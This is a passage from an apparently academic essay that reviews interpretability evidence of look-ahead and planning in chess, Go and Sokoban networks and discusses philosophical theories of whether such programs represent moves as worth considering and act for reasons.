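These results are strong evidence that Leela's network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. But they cover only difficult puzzles that the network solves, and the effects were weaker when the opponent's reply was not a capture on the square the first piece had moved to. The study also followed a single line of play, so it could not show whether the network compares different lines.

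### Comparing two lines

Cruz (2025) tested that comparison in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He found 609 positions with two good first moves, each leading to a different continuation, in which Leela's network gave each move a probability of about a half. When he disrupted the activity on the square where the second line's later move would land, the network often became more likely to choose the first line, and vice versa.

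A chess player who is torn between two moves and comes to doubt the follow-up to one will similarly lean towards the other. So there is some evidence that two options compete inside the network partly on the basis of what each would lead to. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with one winning line, and Cruz picked positions where the network was evenly divided, so it may not weigh alternatives this way in every position.

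Cruz found that Leela's network also carries some information about the player's third and fourth moves in a line, though a probe could read the fourth only poorly. Probes can also find the opponent's replies, but disrupting the squares where those replies land has little direct effect unless the player's own moves use the same squares. The reason is unclear, but Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter.

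### Finding the right move and playing another

Look-ahead does not always determine which move the network ranks highest. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the last step of Leela's network, which turns activity into move probabilities, to the activity of earlier layers. This shows which move the network would rank highest if it stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, a middle or late layer ranked the right move first, but the final layers replaced it with a wrong one. The team collected 8,648 of these puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles".

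When the tests of Jenner and colleagues were repeated on this collection, the later move could still be read from the network with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Disrupting the information about that move still lowered the probability of the correct first move. Look-ahead was therefore still influencing the network's choice, but something else outweighed it.

Sandmann and colleagues think the network forgot these solutions because it had learned to prefer safe play. In 87% of the forgotten puzzles, the winning line gives up material, at least temporarily, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. Its later layers also gave more weight to protecting its own king and reducing the opponent's threats. When the team altered the network's activity to reduce the weight it gave to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

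This intervention shows that caution affects the choice, but it is less clear whether the intervention restores solutions that caution had suppressed. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same intervention also solved about a third of those that the network had not solved at *any* layer, and it made the network fail 129 that it had solved before. Part of the gain may come from making the network bolder in general, which helps in puzzles because so many of the answers are sacrifices.

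The network's training does not seem to have favored this caution in the forgotten puzzles. When the team ran the search that supplies Leela's training targets, it gave the correct move 93% of its visits on average. The most likely explanation is that the network learned to favor safe moves because they are usually right in ordinary games, and it still favors them in positions where they are wrong. With enough search, the complete program still finds the winning move.

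The chess findings have held up since 2024, although a future move can influence the network's choice without determining it. They have had less independent testing than the number of papers suggests, because all three teams ran their interventions on essentially the same Leela network. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in other Leela networks, but did not repeat the interventions on those networks.

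### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a small warehouse and onto marked targets. A box pushed into the wrong place can make the puzzle impossible to solve, so it helps to think before moving. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a model-free program that plays Sokoban well had learned to predict the results of its actions, even though nobody had built in that ability.

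The program's network carries a memory from step to step and updates it three times before each action. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the program would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Drawn as arrows on the board, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Probes that used the network's activity did far better than probes that used only the visible board.

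These routes developed as the network calculated, some forwards from a box and others backwards from a target. In some puzzles the arrows first traced an obvious route that would not work and then switched to a longer one. In others, a box's route changed to lead to a different target. The team also made the program stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 puzzles, which gave it 15 extra updates in each. During this pause, the routes that the probes read predicted the program's later actions with steadily increasing accuracy.

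To test whether the program acts on these routes, the team built puzzles with a short and a long route to the same result. Without intervention, the program took the short route. The team then added the probe's direction for "never" to the squares on the short route and a directional arrow at the start of the long route, using the same kind of addition as in Othello. They counted a success only if the program then solved the whole puzzle by the long route.

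| Layer changed | Program walks the long way | Same, with random directions | Program pushes the box the long way | Same, with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random directions also sometimes sent the program the long way, so the evidence is the gap between the columns, which is large, especially in the third layer. An isolated nudge would be unlikely to produce a complete alternative solution so often. The activity that the probes detect seems to be a plan that guides a whole series of actions.

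Bush and colleagues say a planner must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They have good evidence that the network they studied forms plans and that these plans influence its actions. Their evidence that it evaluates plans is mainly examples in which it replaces a poor route with a better one. These examples suggest evaluation but don't show how the network rates a route. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether the finding extends to networks and environments in general.

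### Could it all be local rules?

A sceptic could explain much of this by supposing that these networks have learned thousands of small rules, each tied to a pattern on the board, and have no general method of looking ahead. For example, Jenner and colleagues note that a network might favour knight forks simply because of their geometric shape, without representing the capture that follows.

The clearest sign of such shortcuts comes from Othello. If Othello-GPT always worked out the board before the legal moves, the full board should become readable in an earlier layer than the correct moves. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often became readable first, and increasingly so towards the end. Near the end, most squares are full and most of the empty ones are legal moves, so a rough rule about an empty square and its neighbours may be enough.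 Yet changing the network's record of the board still changed its predictions in these late positions, with only 0.11 errors per position. The network seems to use both the board and the shortcuts.

The simplest version of the sceptic's explanation does not fit the evidence from Leela's network. A rule about the shape of a fork would give no special role to the square where a *later* move will land. But the sceptic can propose that the network recognises bigger patterns. Experienced players recognise many checkmates at sight, and a pattern for the checkmate in the example could include h4, which the rook can already reach. Disrupting h4 would then spoil the pattern even if the network never represented the rook as having moved.

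Two findings count against this reply. Blocking only what the rook would do from h4 has a large effect, and Cruz found that the same attention head handles similar sequences of squares whether they come early or late in a line. That looks more like a reusable method than a set of separate patterns. Cruz still says he cannot definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. He suggests testing the network on chess with slightly different rules, where familiar patterns would sometimes give the wrong answer.

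Bush and colleagues tried something similar in Sokoban. They gave their program puzzles with more boxes than in training, and puzzles in which walls appeared or vanished partway through, and they show examples in which the plan adapted. Memorised solutions can't easily explain this. Local rules of another kind might, because the routes grew piece by piece, and a rule about a square and its neighbours might account for each extension. But the pieces join into a route that the program then follows, and a search procedure written by a programmer also consists of small steps, none of which looks ahead by itself.

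## Does such a program represent a move as worth considering?

The policy network produces a prior for every legal move, and anyone running the program can print these priors without using a probe. In the earlier example with three legal moves, move A had a prior of 0.60. Two people can agree on how the network computed that number and how the search uses it, and still disagree about whether the number is *about* move A in the way that a chess player's thought "I should look at that knight move" is about the knight move. The answer depends on what it takes for a state to have content, and the main theories of intentional states differ on that.

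### Dennett and the early queen

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014) explains them using his example of a chess computer. From the *physical stance*, one applies the laws of physics to the circuits. From the *design stance*, one assumes that the machine works as designed and follows the algorithm. From the *intentional stance*, one treats the machine as an intelligent opponent who knows the rules and wants to win, and works out what such an opponent would do. Often only the third is practical. Dennett thought it misplaced to keep asking whether the computer *really* has beliefs, because he defined an intentional system as any system whose behaviour people can explain and predict by crediting it with beliefs and desires.

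Lee Sedol had to take this stance when he played AlphaGo in Seoul. As Bridewell points out in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems*, Lee could not predict AlphaGo's moves from its code, so he had to ask what a rational opponent would do. Bridewell thinks that nothing in AlphaGo's structure corresponds to a belief or an intention, but that this doesn't make the stance any less useful.

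Dennett describes a designer of chess programs who complained about a rival program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." Attributing this belief to the program was useful, since an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But no part of the program represented anything like "I should get my queen out early", and the habit emerged from the rest of what the program did.

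Unlike the early queen, a prior is a distinct part of the program, but it may produce no matching pattern in the play. For someone who sees only the moves AlphaGo plays, supposing that it wants to win helps to predict them. Adding that it thinks move A is worth considering hardly helps, because the program may examine A at length and then play B. The addition is more useful to someone who can also watch the search, since she can predict that the search will go to A early and leave it if the results are poor. But someone with that much access can probably also use the selection rule, which predicts the visits exactly. So Dennett's test supports "AlphaGo wants to win" much better than it supports "AlphaGo regards A as worth considering".

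The test also applies to the policy network without the search. *Agents and Devices* (2018) cites this network as a system that strongly invites the intentional stance even though it only reacts to the position in front of it. A mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" takes one line. But "it plays what a strong human would play" is just as short and fits AlphaGo's network better. The two descriptions give different predictions wherever strong humans habitually go wrong, since a network trained to copy them should tend to make the same mistakes. DeepMind trained a copy of the network further by reinforcement learning, and the copy beat the original in most of their games, so the original was far from playing to win as well as a network of its kind could.

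Dennett argues in *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review) that nobody knows how Garry Kasparov's brain finds its moves, least of all Kasparov, so there is no evidence yet that it works very differently from Deep Blue. This is a fair warning against assuming that a human player has a real thought about the knight move while the program has only arithmetic, but it gives no reason to assume that the two are similar.

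### List's stricter test

Dennett defines an intentional system as anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) worries that this definition makes agency depend largely on the observer. He keeps the intentional stance but treats its success as evidence of agency rather than as the definition. He compares this success to a driving licence, which is evidence that its owner can drive but is not what makes them able to drive. The evidence is especially good when the intentional stance is *indispensable*, meaning that no other explanation would work as well.

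List thinks that a simple chess computer fails this test. Suppose it scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. We can say that it considers its options and chooses the best, but we can also describe it as a fixed function that takes each position to the next one, without mentioning options. The second description seems to explain the behaviour equally well, so List thinks we over-interpret the computer if we treat it as an agent that makes choices. He takes the same view of a thermostat. He acknowledges that if we need the scores to specify the function, someone might object that the second description still involves choice. He also allows that a system might be so complex that we could not, in practice, explain it in non-intentional terms, and it would then have the same claim to agency as a person.

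AlphaGo seems to pass List's test for some purposes and fail it for others. One line of algebra explains how the prior steers the search, and adding that the program thinks A deserves attention explains nothing more. It is much harder to explain why the network gives A a prior of 0.60 and not 0.06. A list of the weights would explain this only in the sense that a list of firing neurons would explain why a player looked at her knight. The best explanations of this kind so far, such as Jenner and colleagues' account of Leela's network, refer to things like the square where a rook will land two moves later. Nobody has offered an equally good explanation that leaves out what the activity represents. List designed his test for whole agents. If we extend it to single states, it gives some support to the claim that these networks represent future moves, but very little to the claim that a prior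 represents a move as worth considering.

In *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, Ward (2025) also ties agency to how useful it is to describe a system in mental terms, and treats this as essentially equivalent to whether the system adapts robustly across a range of environments. A program trained only on chess or Go might do badly by that standard, since it may be unable to act coherently anywhere else. But breadth seems less important for whether a particular state has content, since a frog that could do almost nothing except catch flies might still represent the fly.

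### Köhler's three conditions

Functionalists think a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role, which consists of what typically produces it, what behaviour it leads to, and how it interacts with other states. *Instrumental Robots* (Köhler 2020) gives the example of representing that there is a beer in the fridge. Seeing the beer typically produces this state, and together with the goal of having a beer it typically leads to opening the fridge. On this view, anything with a state that plays this role represents that there is a beer in the fridge, whether the state consists of neurons or of numbers in a computer.

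Köhler uses three conditions for agency from Christian List, whose test appears above, and the philosopher Philip Pettit. An agent has:

1. states that represent how things are in its environment;
2. motivational states that specify how it requires things to be;
3. the capacity to process both, so that it acts suitably when its environment doesn't match what it requires.

He argues that AlphaGo Zero probably meets all three, at least once it has learned enough. It has states that change when it receives a new position, and these combine with what it has learned about winning to produce states about how to win from that position. It tends to play moves that lead to victory, so it plausibly has a state that aims at winning. Given how it represents the board, it also acts in ways that tend to bring about victory.

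The conditions are very easy to meet, as Köhler stresses. He is asking who should be held responsible when machines cause harm, and for that purpose he mostly assumes that such programs are agents. He calls them "minimal agents", a class that also includes animals and children. The simple chess computer seems to qualify as well, though List now thinks that saying it makes choices would be over-interpretation.

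A more serious problem is that Köhler infers AlphaGo Zero's states mainly from what the program can do, while a functionalist needs states inside the program that actually play these roles. Experiments on related networks help with the first condition, since changing Othello-GPT's record of the board changed the moves it predicted in the right way. The motivational state is harder to find. During training, the results of games adjust the network, but when the trained program plays, its search visits moves with good averages more often, and it plays the most visited one. A functionalist could reply that this arrangement is the program's desire to win, because it makes the program do what such a desire would make it do. That reply seems reasonable, but it means that the desire is spread across the search procedure and is not a single state.

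The prior doesn't fit neatly into either of the first two conditions. A belief that A is the best move, together with a desire to win, should lead the program to play A. The prior only leads the search to *look* at A, and its influence shrinks each time the search visits A. The human state most similar in role may be having a move come to mind, which draws the player's attention but gives way to whatever she then discovers.

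This is a fairly good functionalist case that the prior marks a move as something to examine. Still, the prior has a much smaller role than a human thought does. A player can wonder why a knight move keeps occurring to her, mention it to a friend, or distrust it because she is tired, whereas the program uses the prior only in a formula for distributing visits. Functionalists need to say how much of the human role a state must have to count as the same kind of state, and Köhler's three conditions don't settle that.

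### Theories based on function

Other philosophers think a state's content depends on its *function*, in the sense in which a heart's function is to pump blood. Hearts also make a noise, but they exist because they pump. A diseased heart still has the function of pumping even though it pumps badly, and similarly a state can have the function of representing something and misrepresent it. Simpler theories have trouble explaining such errors. Lyre (2019), in *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?*, notes that if a representation means whatever causes it, it can never misrepresent anything.

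Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan both developed theories of this kind, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them among the prominent advocates of a representational approach to belief. Dretske emphasised what a state indicates and how learning puts the state in control of behaviour. If a rat learns to press a lever when it hears a tone, some state in its brain comes to control the pressing *because* that state indicates the tone. The state thereby acquires the function of indicating the tone, and it misrepresents if it occurs when there is no tone.

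Millikan looked instead at whatever uses the representation, which she called its consumer. A honeybee's dance sends other bees in a certain direction, and they find nectar in the normal way only if there is nectar there. The dance therefore represents where the nectar is. In a more recent theory in this tradition, Nicholas Shea asks which information a system uses to achieve the results that evolution or learning has stabilised.

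Training is a plausible source of functions for a neural network, because it adjusts the weights to bring the output closer to a target. If we follow Dretske, we look at what training made the prior indicate, which is the moves of strong humans in AlphaGo and how the search divides its visits in AlphaGo Zero. If we follow Millikan, we look at the prior's consumer, the search. The search has to find a strong move with a limited number of visits, and the prior helps it do so only if moves with high priors tend to be worth examining.

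Millikan also thought that some simple representations describe and direct at the same time. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call represents both that there is food and that the chicks should come. A prior might be one of these representations, which would explain why it looks like both an estimate and an instruction.

Function-based theories have a well-known difficulty when several contents fit the same history. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which in its pond are nearly always flies, so its state could represent a fly, food, or a small dark thing. Similarly, AlphaGo's training might have made the prior represent what a strong human would play, or only which move comes next in a record from KGS, the server that supplied its training games. Nothing in the training distinguished these two contents, so "an expert would play this" is partly a convenient label.

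These theories also make content depend on the past. If someone produced AlphaGo's weights by rolling dice, the resulting program would play the same moves, but its priors would initially have no functions and so no content. Some people think this refutes the theories. Others accept it because they don't see how else a state could have a function that it can fail to perform.

### Searle and Lyre on borrowed meaning

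All the theories so far could credit a machine with intentional states of some kind. In *Minds, Brains and Programs*, John Searle (1980) argues that intentionality in people and animals is a product of causal features of their brains, and that running a program is never sufficient for it by itself. He imagines himself in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People pass in characters, and he follows the rules and passes out sensible replies without understanding any Chinese.

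SIUE's *Searle*, a set of lecture notes on Searle's argument, concludes that a chess computer probably has at most *derivative* intentionality, which depends on that of its programmers. Words in a cookbook have this kind of meaning, because people use them to mean things. On this view, AlphaGo's prior means whatever DeepMind's engineers use it to mean, presumably the probability that a strong human would play the move, but it would not follow that the program itself represents anything.

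It is less obvious how people could lend meaning to what a network learns on its own. Nobody decided what the patterns of activity in Othello-GPT would stand for, and the first researchers to study them looked for black and white discs when the network was distinguishing the player's discs from the opponent's. It is hard to see how the researchers could have lent the network a distinction they had not thought of. Searle could reply that they discovered only a causal structure, which acquired meaning when someone interpreted it. No experiment on the network could refute this, since any experiment would reveal only more causal structure. But experiments on brains reveal causal structure too, and his argument leaves open which features of the brain make the difference.

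Lyre is more generous about games. He distinguishes what a symbol refers to from its role in a system of rules. You can't learn from grammar alone that the word "tree" refers to trees. A knight in chess, however, doesn't refer to anything outside the game, and it is a knight because of how the rules let it move. So a program that has learned these roles might have everything it needs for meaning *within* the game. Lyre suggested in 2019 that analysing the inside of a network could show whether it had learned such roles, and the Othello experiments are a good example of that kind of analysis.

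Lyre then raises a different doubt, based on a thought experiment by Ludwig Wittgenstein. A god creates an exact copy of part of England in the wilderness, and it exists for only two minutes. One of its inhabitants does just what an English mathematician does when calculating. Lyre reads Wittgenstein as denying that this man is calculating, because he does not belong to any practice of mathematics. If games also need a shared practice, in which people can hold one another to the rules, then AlphaGo does not play Go. Lyre calls this argument radical and controversial, and he himself holds that the grounding of meaning comes in degrees.

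However, he seems to apply this inconsistently. He credits translation programs with an indirect social grounding because they learn from texts written by members of a community of speakers, but he says that none of the Alpha programs has any grounding beyond the game. This is plausible for AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules. But AlphaGo learned from millions of positions from games between people, so it should get the same credit as the translation programs. And if AlphaGo's prior means that a strong human would play a move, then the prior is about people as well as stones, and so refers to something outside the game.

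### What would make a prior wrong?

Suppose that the prior does have a content. To find out which one, we can ask what would count as an error, since a state's content determines what would make it mistaken. Here are four candidates:

| Possible content | What would be an error | AlphaGo | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| "An expert would play this" | Experts rarely play it | Training corrects this error | Training ignores it |
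| "Search will spend visits here" | Search goes elsewhere | Training ignores it | Training corrects this error |
| "Examine this" | None, though it may be bad advice | Fits how search uses the prior | Fits how search uses the prior |
| "This is good" | The move is weak | Training corrects it only where experts avoid weak moves | Training corrects it only where search finds the weakness |

A single case can't show that a probability is wrong, so AlphaGo's network hasn't necessarily made a mistake if it gives a move a prior of 0.60 and the human plays something else. It has made a mistake if, across many positions where it gives a move 0.60, humans play that move only a third of the time.

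Move 37 is a useful test for AlphaGo because the accuracy of the move's prior probability, apparently about 1 in 10,000, depends on what the prior means. The number was probably about right if it means "an expert would play this", since almost no human would have played the move, but it was badly wrong if it means "this is good". Further training on human games would not have raised it much, so the errors that such training corrects are failures to predict people.

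AlphaGo Zero's training compares its priors with how the search divides its visits among moves, which suggests that a high prior means "search will spend visits here". The reading "an expert would play this" doesn't work, because AlphaGo Zero became stronger than a network that was better at predicting professionals' moves. If its priors were about experts, many of them would be mistakes that didn't harm its play and that its training didn't correct.

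But the prior partly determines the visits it would be predicting. In the earlier example, move C had a prior of 0.01, and the search would normally finish its 1,600 simulations without trying it. The low prior would then have been an almost perfect prediction of where the visits would go. But C might have been the best move on the board, and the low prior helped prevent the visit that would have started to reveal this. DeepMind added noise to the priors during self-play, which makes sense only if a low prior on a strong move is a fault. Predicting the visits is valuable only because they are a good guide to which moves are strong.

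AlphaGo Zero's prior for a move could at most mean "this is better than the alternatives", not "this is good", because the priors in a position have to add up to 1. If five moves all win easily, and the network treats them alike, none can have a prior above 0.20. The priors also add up to 1 when every move loses, so they can't show that all the moves are bad. The program has other numbers for grading moves, the value estimate and the average results. "This is good" more naturally describes what the outputs of Ruoss and colleagues' searchless chess network mean, since that network estimates separately how highly Stockfish would rate each move.

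Even the comparative version doesn't fit AlphaGo, which played better with priors from its original policy network than with priors from the stronger copy. The search used the priors as suggestions, and the network that was better at choosing moves didn't supply the better suggestions.

That leaves "examine this", which fits how both programs use the prior. An instruction, like the shopping list in Anscombe's example, isn't false when things fail to match it. It might be unwise, and the search might not carry it out because other moves have given better results. AlphaGo's network acquired this role when DeepMind connected it to a search and kept it there in preference to the stronger network. Its training had only taught it to predict human moves. If selection by engineers can give a state a function, as natural selection gave hearts theirs, AlphaGo's prior has two functions, predicting expert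 moves and proposing moves to examine.

In AlphaGo Zero, the prior has both functions in each cycle of training. During search, it directs which moves the program visits, as the shopper's list directs what he buys. Training then changes the network so that its priors fit what the search did, as the detective corrects his list to fit what the shopper bought. It would therefore be arbitrary to call the prior only an estimate or only an instruction.

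However, the instruction depends on a search that uses the prior. When DeepMind had AlphaGo Zero's network play its highest-rated move without looking ahead, the same number directly determined the move, so a high prior meant something more like "play this".

None of the four candidates is quite the same as "this is *worth* considering", which step (1) of the argument needs. A queen sacrifice can be worth considering even if it turns out to be a blunder, but neither program's training rewards the network for suggesting such moves. Suppose AlphaGo Zero gives a move like this 10 of its 1,600 visits and then abandons it. If the training target simply follows the visits, it will push the move's prior towards about 0.006. Human game records have a similar bias, because they contain the moves people played but not the ones they considered and rejected.

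The better argument for "worth considering" is therefore Millikan's kind, which starts from how the search uses the prior. The search finds good moves efficiently only when the moves with high priors are worth examining. If that condition is part of the prior's content, a high prior is mistaken when examining the move wastes visits, as it should be if the prior represents the move as worth considering. A theory that takes content from the training target alone would give the two programs' priors different contents, neither of which would be "worth considering".

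### Could a lookup table do the same?

The philosopher Ned Block described a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in an enormous table. It behaves intelligently, but Block thought it would plainly have no intelligence of its own. We can imagine a similar table for Go that lists the move AlphaGo would play in every position. A program that used this table would play as well as AlphaGo without assigning priors to moves or examining any of them.

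Nobody could build this table. Each of the 361 points on the board can be empty, black or white, which gives 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 10¹⁷². Many of those are illegal, but there are still far more legal Go positions than atoms in the observable universe. An impossible machine shouldn't affect how we interpret the evidence about real ones. A program that runs on ordinary computers and plays well in positions nobody has ever seen can't be relying on a table. But Block wanted to know what intelligence consists in, and for that he only needed the table to be conceivable.

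Lyre thinks the objection works against Deep Blue but becomes less plausible the more a system learns by itself. He is probably wrong about Deep Blue, because calculating millions of new positions is different from looking up stored answers. Learning is also not enough to answer Block, since a program for noughts and crosses can teach itself to play by adjusting a table with one entry for each position, and it still uses that table when it has finished learning. The trained networks differ from such a program because they use the same machinery for many positions. Othello-GPT, for instance, still predicted legal moves after an opening that the team had removed from its training games.

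Theories disagree about whether this difference in machinery matters. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, argues that what someone believes depends entirely on their actual and potential behaviour and conscious experience. On this view, if the table and AlphaGo would behave alike in every situation, and neither has any experiences, they should have the same beliefs. Dennett's definition, taken literally, has the same consequence. List could say that the table's behaviour was good evidence of agency until someone looked inside. Functionalists can deny that the table has the same states as AlphaGo, because it goes straight from position to move with nothing in between to play the roles of those states. Searle would say that neither machine has intentional states just by running its program.

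The claim that a program *considers* moves is harder for a view like Schwitzgebel's than a claim about beliefs in general. If AlphaGo's behaviour is only the stones it plays, then, as the table shows, that behaviour doesn't reveal which moves the program examined. If the visits made by the search also count as behaviour, then AlphaGo and the table no longer behave alike. Either way, defending step (1) requires looking at what the program does between receiving a position and playing a move.

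So the attribution depends heavily on the theory, but some disagreements are deeper than others. Even complete knowledge of AlphaGo's network would not give Searle a reason to change his mind, because he denies that facts of that kind are sufficient. Followers of Dretske and Millikan disagree about much less. They could agree that the prior has a content and argue about whether training or use determines that content. Functionalism and Millikan's theory provide the best case for saying that a program represents a move as worth considering. That case applies to the policy network and the search together, since the network would produce the same priors without a search to consider the moves.

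## Does choosing a move by search count as acting for a reason?

Suppose a program does represent a move as worth considering. The move is then an option for the program, but a reason is something that counts in favor of an option. When a chess player moves her knight to fork her opponent's king and rook, the fork is her reason for choosing that move. If a program also acts for reasons, something in it must play the role that the fork plays for her.

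### What could speak for a move?

The prior can't by itself be the reason for a move, because it directs the search to the move without recording anything good about it. Better candidates are a line of play the search predicts, an estimated chance of winning, or a threat the network detects.

Suppose AlphaZero searches a position where a knight move would fork the king and rook, and the search has visited that move 100 times. Twenty visits stopped before the knight captured the rook, and their values averaged 0.10. The other eighty reached the capture and averaged 0.60. The knight move's average is therefore 0.50, compared with 0.30 for the best alternative, a pawn move. If the search continues like this, the program will play the knight move. Had the rook stood one square to the left, no line would have included the capture, the knight move's average would have stayed near 0.10, and most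 visits would have gone to the pawn move.

So the predicted capture affects which move the program plays. But a line of play only describes what would happen, and the search examines lines that end badly as well as lines that end well. The average of 0.50 favours the move but doesn't show why, since an attack on the king could have produced the same number. Someone who knew only the average would be like a player who makes a move because a grandmaster told her it wins, and whose reason is therefore the grandmaster's word rather than the fork.

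The search comes closer to having the fork as a reason when it uses the result of the capture to evaluate the knight move. It then combines a prediction of where the move leads with an evaluation of that outcome, which looks a good deal like Davidson's pairing of belief and desire.

A threat that the network detects without search could also count for or against a move. When Sandmann and colleagues reduced the weight Leela's network gave to the opponent's threats, the network often chose a bolder move. But a network might register a threat only as a sign that the position is dangerous, without connecting it to the move that would allow it. A search tree makes this connection explicit, because the threat appears on the branch that begins with that move.

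### Butlin on what makes a system an agent

Only an agent can act for a reason, and many systems that produce useful outputs are not agents. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), the philosopher Patrick Butlin tries to identify which ones are, starting from Dretske's theory of action. On that theory, a bird's peck at a red pellet is an action if the bird learned to peck when in a certain internal state because that state indicates red pellets. The learning requirement excludes a thermostat, whose builders supplied the link between its internal state and the heating.

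Butlin thinks this is still too broad because it would include AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. AlexNet learned to label pictures of pandas correctly because certain patterns of its activity correlate with pandas. Like a heart, it has a function but doesn't pursue a goal.

AlexNet learned by *supervised learning*, in which every training example comes with the correct answer. Its answer to one picture didn't affect which picture it received next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward instead of the correct answer, and its actions affect the situations it will face later. To do well over a whole game, it has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can get rewards, even if those actions bring no immediate reward.

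Butlin explains how this works using Q-learning, a model-free method that DeepMind's DQN program used to learn Atari games. For each action a in a state s, the program keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow. After acting, it finds itself in a new state, s′, and adjusts its earlier estimate in the direction of this error:

**R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)**

Here R is the reward it has just received, a′ is the action it rates highest in the new state, and γ is a number that determines how heavily later rewards count. Suppose a program learns chess in this way, with a reward of 1 for winning, no reward before the end of the game, and γ set to 1. It rates a rook sacrifice at 0.2, plays it, and reaches a position where it rates its best move at 0.8. The error is 0 + 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so its estimate for the sacrifice goes up. Over many games, its estimates for the moves that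 prepare a win go up too.

On Butlin's "instrumental view", something is an agent if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. Some of its outputs depend on the inputs it gets, and a process that involves learning has made them do so.
2. That process is sensitive to instrumental value. In other words, information about how outputs affect later inputs influences the process, which serves to increase a specific kind of feedback over whole episodes of interaction.

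These conditions concern how a system came to behave as it does. A program therefore remains an agent after its training ends, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. But a perfect imitation of that program, made by supervised learning, would not be an agent. The moves in its training data were there because they led to rewards, but the imitation learned only to reproduce them. Butlin accepts that, for the same reason, an exact replica of an adult human that formed by chance in a swamp would not immediately be an agent.

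Someone might prefer to look at what happens inside a system when it chooses, rather than at its history. Butlin replies that neither AlexNet nor DQN does much reasoning when choosing, so this approach would not easily explain why only DQN is an agent. That is a good reply if we already agree that DQN is an agent, but it is less persuasive for systems that do a lot of computation before each choice, such as chess programs that use search.

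### AlphaGo's mixed training

AlphaGo is a harder case than DQN because DeepMind trained its parts in different ways. Its policy network learned to predict human moves, so on Butlin's view it imitates human players and is not an agent. The copy that DeepMind improved by reinforcement learning does qualify as an agent, but AlphaGo didn't use that copy's priors when it played.

The value network is an intermediate case. Its training was supervised, since it learned from positions labelled with the eventual winner. But the labels came from games that the improved copy played against itself, and from them the network learned which positions tend to lead to wins. Butlin allows that an agent can learn by Monte Carlo control, in which a system plays many games, averages the results that followed each action, and favours the actions with better averages. AlphaGo's value network and search together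 do something similar, since the network summarises the results of past games and the search favours moves that lead to promising positions. It seems fair to count the whole program as an agent even though its policy network alone is not one.

AlphaGo Zero is much easier to classify because its own moves determined which positions it learned from, and its value estimates were trained on the results of those games.

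Butlin says that planning with a supplied model is not enough for agency without learning, so a conventional chess program that searches using rules and evaluation formulas written by programmers fails his test. Yet such a program could find the same knight fork as AlphaZero and play it because the same line wins a rook. Its failure to learn doesn't seem to change the role the predicted capture plays in the choice. If the program can't act for reasons, this must be because it has no goal of its own that winning the rook could serve.

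### Why looking ahead might matter

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) distinguishes several forms of agency and argues that artificial reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency. He says that learners that also search forward using a model of the environment are capable of something more, which "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

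The rook sacrifice shows why forward search might make this difference. A model-free program plays the sacrifice because similar sacrifices led to wins during training. When it chooses the move, it may have only a high estimate for it and no representation of the coming attack. A program that searches forward represents the attack when it chooses, and the attack's predicted success helps determine the choice.

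The two programs would also respond differently if the rules changed so that knights could no longer capture rooks. Given the new rules, the search program would no longer find the capture and could give up the fork immediately. The model-free program would probably keep playing the fork until further training lowered its estimate.

Cushman (2013) describes a similar division in human decision-making, between a system that attaches value to actions themselves and one that values outcomes and uses a causal model to work out which actions lead to them. Most people have driven towards their old office when they meant to go somewhere else. The habit is theirs and once served a purpose, but they have no reason that day to make the turn.

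According to *Agency as a functional kind* (2026), agency itself requires the ability to model the outcomes of one's possible actions. That would exclude DQN, and perhaps the driver on the way to the old office. Butlin's graded view seems better because it lets us say that the driver is still acting, though not for a good reason and perhaps not for any reason.

### Intent without a model

In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue that a system can have intentions without planning. They compare model-free programs to the fast, intuitive thinking that psychologists call System 1, and point out that many human habits are intentional. They also mention Davidson's remark that we can't suppose people deliberate whenever they act intentionally.

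Ashton and Franklin take their definition of intent from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if she wants it, believes her action might bring it about, and acts because of that belief. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a program wants whatever its reward function directly rewards, and that perhaps it believes an action might bring about an outcome if training made the action more likely because it led to that outcome. They admit this may stretch the idea of belief too far, because a program without a model doesn't know what its action will lead to.

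Ashton and Franklin therefore consider another of Duff's tests, which says that people intend an effect if they would regard their action as a failure without it. For programs that estimate values, they propose a test based on disappointment. We might treat a sharp fall in the estimate after a move as disappointment, since it would show that things had gone worse than the program predicted.

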